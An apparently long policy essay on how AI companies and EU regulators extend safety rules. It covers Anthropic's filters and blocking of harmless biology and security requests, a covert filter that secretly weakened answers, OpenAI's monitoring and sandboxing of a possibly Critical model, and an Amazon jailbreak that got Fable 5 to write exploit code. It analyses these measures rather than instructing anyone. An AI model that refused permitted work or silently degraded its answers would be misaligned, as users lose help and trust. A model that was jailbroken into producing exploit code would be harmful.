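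At first the classifiers did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though the threshold did. Anthropic was already considering whether to add some of these, and by June 2026 its standard classifiers covered chemical weapons. This was a smaller step than extending them to hacking, because the company's stated reason for the classifiers had included chemical weapons from the beginning.

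### Four kinds of hacking request

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, partly because it was so good at defeating computer security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders of important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a wider release.

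On 9 June it released a successor in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, was the same model with extra filters. When a filter triggers in the chat app, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

The original reason for filtering also applied well to hacking, since a very capable model could help a stranger do serious damage they could not have done alone. The difficulty was separating that person's requests from everyone else's. Anthropic later published the four categories that its classifiers try to distinguish.

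| Category | Examples | Anthropic's intention for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
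| Benign | Writing secure code, debugging, installing patches, studying how malware works | Allow |

Anthropic explains why it drew these lines, which makes them easier to criticise. It prohibits the first group of activities because they help attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly practise some of them, such as evading detection or copying data out of a network, but prohibits these anyway because they could do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

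Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that widely available tools would also find, so that people can fix them, but it tries to block the search for flaws that no other model can find. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw from December 2021. A model that found Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been dangerous, but finding it today doesn't help an attacker because every scanner already detects it.

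Anthropic's limit loosens as rival models improve, whereas the Delaney Clause grew stricter as chemists' instruments improved. Loosening the limit makes sense if its purpose is to prevent additional harm. But if every company judges its filters by what its rivals allow, each release gives the others a reason to allow more.

### The safety margin

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Requests have to look very clearly safe to get through, so that disguised dangerous ones are more likely to be blocked. The company calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

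Some invented figures show what such a margin buys. Suppose that 10,000 requests touch on computer security and 100 of them are harmful.

| Invented figures | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) | 200 | 2,000 |

The larger margin stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 1,800 more harmless ones, or 200 harmless requests for each harmful one. That tradeoff may be justified to prevent a weapon that could kill thousands of people. It is harder to justify for ordinary computer break-ins, especially if many of the 1,800 requests came from people trying to prevent them.

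### Why defenders need the same help

A bank may hire a tester to break into its own network. She looks for an unexpected way in, gives herself more privileges once inside and moves from one machine to the next, as a criminal would, but with the bank's permission. A classifier can't detect that permission from her request, just as image-matching software can't detect consent from an intimate picture.

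Biologists have a similar problem. Anthropic points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. But the narrow filter of 2025 did not block most biology, whereas a hacking filter affects people who need the dangerous knowledge in their daily work. Blocking them can leave flaws unfixed for attackers to find. Security specialists have long thought that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly, and the US government agrees.

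Anthropic's solution is to check the person as well as the request. Its Cyber Verification Program began in mid-April 2026, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter by a security practitioner. The practitioner was blocked one morning and had approval that afternoon. Two weeks after the programme began, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders.

By October Anthropic's programme had three tiers, which the company describes in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and *Real time cyber safeguards*. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access, or for Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. People who don't apply can still use its public models to review code and find flaws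 in their own software, but the classifiers may interrupt them if they analyse malware. Anthropic had earlier classed studying malware as benign, so its filters still seem to cover more than its stated reason justifies.

Verification lets a company keep a strict filter and still help some defenders, which a classifier that only reads requests can't do. Its drawback, as with age checks, is that people must identify themselves to get help they can lawfully receive. Anthropic may turn down applicants if it can't confirm their identity or if their government might force them to share their access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions are sensible, but they give a private company a say in who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes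 this as a new centre of power in the field.

### From some biology to almost all of it

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a much wider filter on biology. It gave its evidence for the filter in the model's *System Card* (2026), a long safety document. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than any of the expert teams. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

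Six teams are too few to prove much, and planning a defence is different from making a weapon. Still, the result suggested that the model could substitute for rare expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. The danger that had justified a narrow filter in 2025 had grown, so there was a good case for widening the filter.

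Anthropic went much further than this evidence required. It later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about health, because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users with no interest in biology got a better model sooner, but a weaker model answered the blocked queries, such as a patient's question about a blood test.

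Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters affect less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the effect is much heavier in some fields. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18 per cent to 55.56 per cent, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The fall may be so steep because developers who use Claude through its programming interface get a refusal by default instead of an answer from Opus 4.8.

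### The hidden filter on AI development

Another filter covered frontier AI development, including the systems that train large models and the design of specialised chips. At launch, this filter was invisible to users. According to Anthropic's original description, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, for instance by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal workings. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

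Anthropic gave several reasons for restricting this work. It feared speeding up rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a filter would stop those most willing to ignore this rule. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with American chips and software.

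Anthropic had a separate reason for keeping the filter invisible. Users can probe a visible filter to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's statement to developers, ClaudeDevs explained that the company had made the filter invisible so it could release the model quickly.

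This reasoning left out how a secret filter affects the people it catches by mistake. Someone blocked by the hacking filter knows it and can complain or use another tool, but a researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may trust it and build an experiment on it. She also can't report an error she doesn't know about, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding out how often its filter was wrong.

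### Safety or commercial advantage?

Researchers noticed the passage within hours of the launch. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which would widen its lead.

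In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends the restriction but not the secrecy. He argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from using its product to develop frontier models, even if some are competitive. He is right that a company need not help its competitors, but a rule that protects a business needs a different defence from one that protects the public. Anthropic had placed the AI-development filter alongside those for biological weapons and hacking, so users would naturally take it for a safety measure.

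The safety case was also weaker than in the other areas. In its own tests, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 could save biology experts substantial time and was the company's strongest model yet at hacking. But it judged that the model was not close to replacing its own scientists and engineers in AI research. A model could still speed up research without replacing researchers, so this finding makes the company's worry less urgent but does not refute it. The harm is also indirect, because a faster rival endangers the public only if its later models turn out to be unsafe.

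If Anthropic were concerned only about careless developers, one would expect it to exempt careful ones. It created verified access for security work and the life sciences, and those were the only two routes it offered to the less restricted version of the improved model it released that September. Howard's objection raises the same doubt, since rapid progress is a risk even when Anthropic makes it. The company could reply that it trusts its own safeguards, but outsiders can't easily confirm that. Together, these points suggest that Anthropic shaped the filter at least partly to suit its commercial position, though they don't prove that the safety reason was a pretext.

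Anthropic gave way within about two days. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, just like those about hacking and biology. Critics had compared the secret filter with the open ones, and this consistency pressure changed how the filter worked but not which category it covered. Willison welcomed the change but wished that the company had dropped the whole category. Because users can now see the filter, Anthropic had to make it broader to keep it robust, and warned of more false positives for a while.

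### The government forces a withdrawal

On 12 June, the day after Anthropic revised its system card, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

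The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the government had singled out one model for something that many others could do. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though. The government might also have reasoned that someone who had found one gap in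 the filters could find a more serious one. Tests of the first gap would not rule that out.

The dispute exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
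- How easily can others discover it?

The answers add up to a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no advantage over existing tools gets a 0, whatever the other answers. Amazon's finding would apparently score very low on this scale, but Anthropic drafted the scale after the event, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners. A scale applied by the government or an independent body would be more convincing.

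The government let a set of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In effect, Anthropic had widened an already large safety margin to stop behaviour that it considered routine defensive work. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days of the model's return.

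### How Anthropic loosened the filters

Over the next few months Anthropic reversed much of this growth. On 7 August it announced a rewritten biology classifier that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and answer students' questions. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5.

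That month, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for improving the security of open-source software and promised to widen verified access for defenders. Anthropic changed the hacking filter with Fable 5.1 in September. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool can expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from that filter.

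These reductions came from two kinds of change. The biology classifier now makes fewer errors because it has become better at recognising harmless questions. The hacking filter improved partly because Anthropic narrowed the rule, so that anyone may now use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Narrowing the rule was a case of levelling down, and a sensible one, because finding flaws is central to defence. Anthropic reported how many fewer interruptions users face, but not how many more harmful requests get through. Neither announcement included a figure for the filter on AI development.

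This correction came quickly, whereas the Delaney Clause remained law for decades after it lost its scientific basis. A company can retrain a classifier without asking a legislature, and it soon hears from paying customers when a filter interrupts their work. Commercial interest made the AI-development filter suspect, but it was probably a useful check on the other filters.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

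Since December 2023, OpenAI has tied its protections to a written scale in its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing with outside experts and tighter security. It later rated models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking as well.

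In August 2026 the company went a level further. It announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. A model is Critical for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems.
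- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end.

The High rating for biology had mainly led OpenAI to prepare for misuse by customers. The possible Critical rating also changed how its own staff could work with Astra before any customer had it. OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection against theft. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent, including during training.

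OpenAI's later statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described how the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It attributed these steps both to Astra's results and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so they did not follow automatically from the rating alone.

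A scale like this gives a company a good answer when a journalist asks why it filters biological weapons but not hacking. The company can reply that it applies one standard to both, that its models reached the danger level in biology first, and that the gap will close when they reach it in hacking. But the answer is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, and OpenAI both writes the thresholds and decides when a model has crossed them. It used that power cautiously when it treated Astra as possibly Critical before the tests were complete.

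### Removing the knowledge instead

Moonshot could not rely on classifiers in the same way because it publishes the weights of many of its models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and a filter on its own servers does not apply to copies that people run elsewhere. To limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

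According to The Next Web, the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. The removal therefore erased about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point gain. The loss may matter more than its size suggests if the lost points came from the most dangerous tasks, but the two scores alone don't show whether they did.

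Developers can remove material from the training data without surveilling users or running a verification programme. But the resulting model can't give the missing knowledge to a hospital's security team while withholding it from criminals. Mistakes are also harder to correct than mistakes in Anthropic's filters. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, and Moonshot can't revise the copies people have downloaded since.

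Downloadable models also affect Anthropic's filters, because Anthropic decides which flaws Fable may look for partly based on what other widely available models can find. As downloadable models get better at hacking, blocking the same help on Claude prevents less harm, and requiring defenders to apply for it becomes harder to justify.

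## The EU AI Act's written test for adding new uses

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves when a safeguard should cover a new danger. In the EU, legislators made part of that decision in advance through the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The act lists high-risk uses of AI and sets out when the European Commission may add another. The Commission must compare a proposed use with those already on the list, which makes consistency pressure part of a formal procedure.

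### Bans, high-risk uses and general-purpose models

Article 5 bans a few uses of AI, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm and, in most cases, inferring employees' emotions at work. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Companies may sell systems for these uses, but they must manage the risks, check the quality of their data and keep technical documentation, among other duties. Similar duties apply to AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

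General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. Their developers have duties regardless of how customers use the models.

### Two conditions and eleven factors

The Commission may add a use to Annex III if it meets two conditions, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*:

1. The system is intended for use in one of the eight areas.
2. Its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is equivalent to or greater than the risk from systems already on the list.

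The second condition is close to an a fortiori argument, except that the new use needs to be only as risky as one already listed. Unlike most people who argue this way, the legislators specified how to compare the two cases, listing eleven factors that the Commission must consider.

The Act also limits the Commission's power to add uses. The Commission may add a use that meets both conditions but doesn't have to, and either the European Parliament or the Council can block an addition within three months, or six if one of them extends the period. The power lasts five years at a time and renews unless Parliament or the Council objects. Creating a ninth area or a new ban requires full legislation.

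The limit to eight areas can matter more than the size of the risk. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots that fall outside the rules on medical devices should count as high-risk. The European Commission replied in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that most of them fit none of the listed uses. Mental health is not one of the eight areas, so a chatbot that endangers suicidal people might fail the first condition unless the Commission treated emotional support as an essential service. American states have passed chatbot laws without such a limit.

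Article 7 also doesn't specify which listed use sets the standard for new ones. If it is the least dangerous one, a single low-risk use listed by mistake lowers the threshold for every later addition. The Commission partly avoided this problem when it considered cameras that detect traffic offences. It compared them with other law enforcement uses and judged them less risky, because traffic offences are typically administrative and have milder consequences than crimes.

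### A worked example: software that screens tenants

Annex III covers software that assesses whether people are creditworthy, but it doesn't clearly cover software that helps landlords choose tenants. The comparison below uses plausible assumptions about both kinds of software, not findings by the Commission.

| Factor | Credit scoring (listed) | Tenant screening (unlisted) | Which looks worse? |
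|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide who gets a loan | Decide who gets a home | Tenant screening |
| Extent of use | Routine among lenders | Less certain | Credit scoring |
| Data | Income, debts, payment history | Much the same, plus past tenancies | Similar |
| Autonomy | Software may refuse an applicant by itself | Landlord usually makes the final choice | Credit scoring |
| Harm so far | Better documented | Little evidence collected | Credit scoring |
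| Possible extent of harm | Expensive credit or none | Worse housing or none | Tenant screening |
| Dependence on the outcome | Applicant can try other lenders | Few vacancies in some cities | Tenant screening |
| Imbalance of power | Large | Large | Similar |
| Ease of reversal | Lender can reconsider | Someone else may have moved in | Tenant screening |
| Benefits | Fewer bad loans | Less unpaid rent | Similar |
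| Protection from existing law | Data protection and consumer credit law | Data protection and anti-discrimination law | Unclear |

Tenant screening looks worse on four factors and credit scoring on three, but the count doesn't decide whether to add tenant screening to the list, because Article 7 gives the factors no weights. An official could apply the test correctly and either leave tenant screening off because they care most about proven harm or add it because they care most about homelessness.

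The first condition needs judgement too, because somebody has to decide whether renting out a flat is an "essential private service". It is also unclear how benefits can affect a comparison of risks, since software that saves landlords money is no less dangerous to the people it wrongly rejects. Benefits make more sense as a reason not to regulate something despite its risk, but Article 7 doesn't explain how to use them that way.

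Several organisations raised tenant screening with the Commission, which neither added it nor ruled it out. The Commission said it would watch essential services closely and use guidelines to clarify many of the suggestions.

### Whether the duties would work, and what they would cost

Article 7 thoroughly covers whether the reason for the original rule applies in the new area, but gives much less coverage to whether the rule would work there. The Commission must consider how well existing law prevents the harm, but need not consider whether documentation and risk management would prevent more of it. It must also weigh the benefits of the AI system, which extra duties might reduce, but not the expense of complying.

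In the invented example near the beginning, area B was more dangerous than area A, but the rule did little there. A use like area B could therefore easily pass the Article 7 test if it fell within the eight areas. The Commission could still decline to add it, and Parliament or the Council could object that the duties would be useless or too expensive. These are safeguards, but they rely on someone raising a point that the test leaves out.

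This design has a reasonable defence. Legislators had already chosen one set of duties for all high-risk uses, and systems that rank job applicants, borrowers and tenants have similar faults, so duties that work for two of these uses will probably work for the third. The defence is weaker for uses whose systems have different faults.

The power to remove uses has a similar gap. The Commission may delete a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and the deletion would not lower the overall level of protection. If a use still poses a significant risk but the duties do nothing to reduce it, the Commission can't delete the use, even though doing so would take away no protection. Article 7 therefore makes it easier to add uses than to remove them.

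### The first review added nothing

The European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to change Annex III or the bans. The Commission must also report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the eight areas should change. It missed the August 2025 deadline for its first annual review, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The Commission finished that review on 20 May 2026 and proposed no addition to Annex III. By early December 2026 it still had not added or proposed one, and its second review was due before the end of the year.

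Many of the requests the European Commission received were arguments from consistency. Annex III covers AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, so some respondents asked why it omits motor and home insurance. Others wanted the act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools extended to migration, where the technology is only classed as high-risk. The Commission replied that it had no evidence that the high-risk duties would fail to protect migrants' rights. It also declined for now to add software that helps authorities decide on firearms licences to Annex III, citing "scant evidence", although mistakes in those decisions could plainly be dangerous.

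The review shows that an institution can resist consistency pressure by insisting on evidence from the new area. However, the Commission's evidence had serious limits. About 20 per cent of the 547 responses to its consultation suggested additions to Annex III. The Commission assumed the other respondents were satisfied with the list, including those who had left the question blank.

The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Almost half fell outside the act or under other EU laws. It studied about 30 per cent in more detail, and roughly a third of these, about 380, concerned the areas in Annex III. Many involved political disinformation, which the annex doesn't clearly cover. But the database relies mostly on news coverage, which is unlikely to include less visible cases, such as software rejecting a prospective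 tenant.

This could make gaps in the list hard to close. Companies will eventually have to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, but most makers of unlisted systems will have no such duty. Unlisted uses, where evidence is most needed, may therefore continue to produce the least of it. A small, temporary reporting duty for uses under review would help the Commission find out whether the full set of duties was justified.

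### Postponed duties and a ban on fake nudes

In November 2025, while the Commission was considering additions, it also proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the duties for uses already on the list. The European Parliament and Council adopted the proposal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
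| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on fake nudes and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. Companies would have had to meet the duties without knowing what counted as compliance. The delay disadvantages people whom these systems misjudge in the meantime. It also means there will be little evidence until at least 2028 on whether the duties work, so any use the Commission adds before then will come under untested rules.

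For fake nudes, by contrast, legislators wrote a new ban with its own justification, that such images are a form of sexual abuse which AI makes possible on a large scale. The review had found that apps which undress people in photographs fell outside the existing bans because they don't manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. The Commission acknowledged this gap rather than trying to stretch the ban on manipulation to cover the apps.

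The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or release a system in either of two situations:

- The system is meant to produce such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this.

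People who use AI break the rule only if they intend to make such material. Virtual fitting rooms remain lawful if they show no intimate parts or if the person has consented. Cartoonish drawings also remain lawful. Investigators may generate child abuse material where national law allows it, and companies may test whether their safeguards prevent its generation.

This extension was more principled than most. Legislators identified a harm that the earlier bans missed, considered lawful uses in detail, and targeted the makers of the software, whom other laws reach less directly. The American Take It Down Act, for example, is not aimed at them.

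The main uncertainty is what counts as "adequate". The legislators tied it partly to the best available safeguards, so the standard will rise without a new vote as those improve. Better safeguards prevent more harm, so they are a better reason to tighten a rule than the more sensitive instruments that tightened the Delaney Clause. The rising standard could still be difficult for developers of downloadable models, who can't update copies that other people hold. The legislators told authorities to take into account how a system is released, but the ban has applied only since 2 December, so nobody yet knows how they will do this.

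### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which is the EU's main law on online platforms. Until then, that category had contained only Google Search and Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT.

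The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. Under the DSA, a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and can return results in any format. Once ChatGPT met that definition and had enough users, the Commission did not have to show that it was as risky as Google Search. In this respect, extending the rules to ChatGPT was easier than adding a use to Annex III.

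OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), the company must assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also undergo annual independent audits, publish a database of the advertisements it shows, and give approved researchers access to data.

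Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued for this classification in *Between search and platform*, months before the decision. They think the case is clearest when ChatGPT searches the web, summarises what it finds and links to the sources, and they cite an estimate that it does this for 46 per cent of queries. They would apply the classification to the other queries too, which ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training, because they think a trained model stores knowledge and retrieves it in response to questions, much as a search engine does with its index.

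That argument is too broad. It would cover almost any knowledgeable chatbot, even one with no connection to the internet, although the DSA's definition refers to searching websites. The DSA also counts people as users of a search engine if they see information that it has "indexed", which is an odd description of a sentence that a model has composed. The Commission's reliance on web search is legally safer, but it ties the duties to a feature that has little to do with some of the dangers, since a chatbot can encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts without searching the web.

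The same software may also fall under different rules depending on where a company puts it. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok on X. X already has duties as a very large platform, so Grok does not escape scrutiny, but a popular chatbot that neither searches the web nor belongs to a large platform might escape it.

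*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how rules fail when they rely on a term that stands in for their real purpose. In 1992 the US Congress required royalties on devices that make digital copies of music, but its definition of a digital recording left out files on computer hard drives. A court later found that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, and the law soon became obsolete. As chatbots change, the term "search engine" could fail in the same way.

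For now, the general duties fit ChatGPT fairly well. Its effects on children, elections and mental health matter whether or not it is a search engine. The advertising database became relevant in August, when ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe. The duty to explain how a service ranks its results fits less well, because ChatGPT often writes a single answer instead of ranking pages.

Lorente and Gardhouse defend the extension mainly by comparing risks. They conclude that ChatGPT raises concerns about illegal content, fundamental rights, democracy and public health as serious as those raised by the largest search engines and platforms. Comparable risk is a good reason to give ChatGPT similar duties, but it doesn't show that the same audits will work on a service that can answer the same question differently each time.

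### Can rules for predictive AI govern generative AI?

A broader form of that doubt comes from Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that policymakers developed most of their tools for predictive AI, which performs one defined task such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. Legislators then applied the same tools to generative systems that write, code and hold conversations. Wang and her co-authors find four differences that make this unreliable:

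- **Purpose.** Predictive systems mostly help people make decisions, so they share risks such as unfairness. A general model may write a children's story or a legal contract, and these have little in common.
- **Testing.** An auditor can check a credit model against records of who repaid. A general model has no single right result to check against, and exam-style tests may reveal little about how it performs in real work.
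- **Legal issues.** Generative AI raises concerns that hardly mattered for predictive systems, so oversight needs other kinds of expertise.
- **Responsibility.** One company may build the model, another adapt it and a third use it, which makes it harder to decide who is at fault.

Wang and colleagues' example of a poor fit is a New Mexico bill that covered generative AI but required companies to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors in a credit model, but nobody can usefully list the factors behind a generated poem. They recommend that legislators regulate uses and their effects, rely sparingly on technical measures such as a model's size, and consider everyone who could prevent a harm, not just the AI company.

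The EU can answer part of this criticism. Its AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, as the critics acknowledge, and Annex III already regulates uses. Job applicants ranked by a chatbot face much the same risk of discrimination as those ranked by a predictive system, so similar duties for employers make sense.

But the act still depends heavily on what a system is intended for, and a general chatbot has no single purpose. Suppose the Commission adds tenant screening to Annex III, and a landlord then pastes twenty applications into ChatGPT and asks for the best three. Because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT for that purpose, the landlord might take on the provider's duties under the act's rules on changing a system's purpose, including technical documentation for a model he knows almost nothing about. OpenAI would normally have to help him, unless it had clearly specified that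 customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The applicants would face the same danger as with specialised software, but the duties would fall on someone who could hardly carry them out.

The best reply to Wang and her co-authors is that a list of high-risk uses can't address every danger. Criminals who want a model's help with a biological weapon won't disclose that use, and the model's developer is often the only company in a position to refuse them. Rules for the model itself are therefore necessary, even if they rely on crude measures such as the computing power used in training. *The governance misspecification problem* offers some support for this. It notes that a speed limit is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although speed is only a rough measure of danger. It recommends that legislators state a rule's purpose and review the rule often,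 so that they notice when the measure stops serving that purpose.

This reply justifies having rules for general models, but not borrowing every tool from predictive AI. Records of serious incidents and clear responsibility for fixing them should carry over fairly easily, but a certificate of accuracy does not, because a chatbot that passed tests on legal questions may still be unreliable at choosing tenants.

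## Experiments on how people and language models widen a category of harm

The judges, legislators and companies in the seven cases had several motives, so it is hard to tell how much a wish for coherence shaped their rules. Psychologists can isolate such influences by changing one thing at a time. Their experiments suggest that people are good at keeping similar judgements in order, but much worse at noticing when the whole set is too high or too low. Language models also treat too many things as harmful, mainly because of how developers train them.

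### Orderly prices built on an accident

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) offered 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The digits have no bearing on a product's value, but they affected the overall level of the students' prices. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The differences between a student's prices still made sense, with more than 95 per cent of students valuing the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

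In another experiment, 90 students named the smallest payment they would accept for listening to an unpleasant noise. They too first considered a price taken from their social security number. Some priced the noises from shortest to longest, and others from longest to shortest.

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
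| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer noises, but the group that began with the shortest noise asked for more at every length. Ariely and colleagues had predicted that people would have little idea of what the first noise was worth, so they would price it fairly close to the number they had just considered, whatever the noise's length. They would then adjust later prices up or down from that first price.

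Something similar could happen to safety rules. A regulator might set a first rule for a mild danger, on little evidence, and then make each later rule stricter in proportion to the danger. That regulator could end up with stricter rules throughout than one who starts with a serious danger and works down to milder ones. Both sets of rules would look consistent, so an auditor who only compared the rules within each set would approve either. When the first rule is partly an accident, as the Delaney Clause was, consistency with it is weak evidence that a later rule is right.

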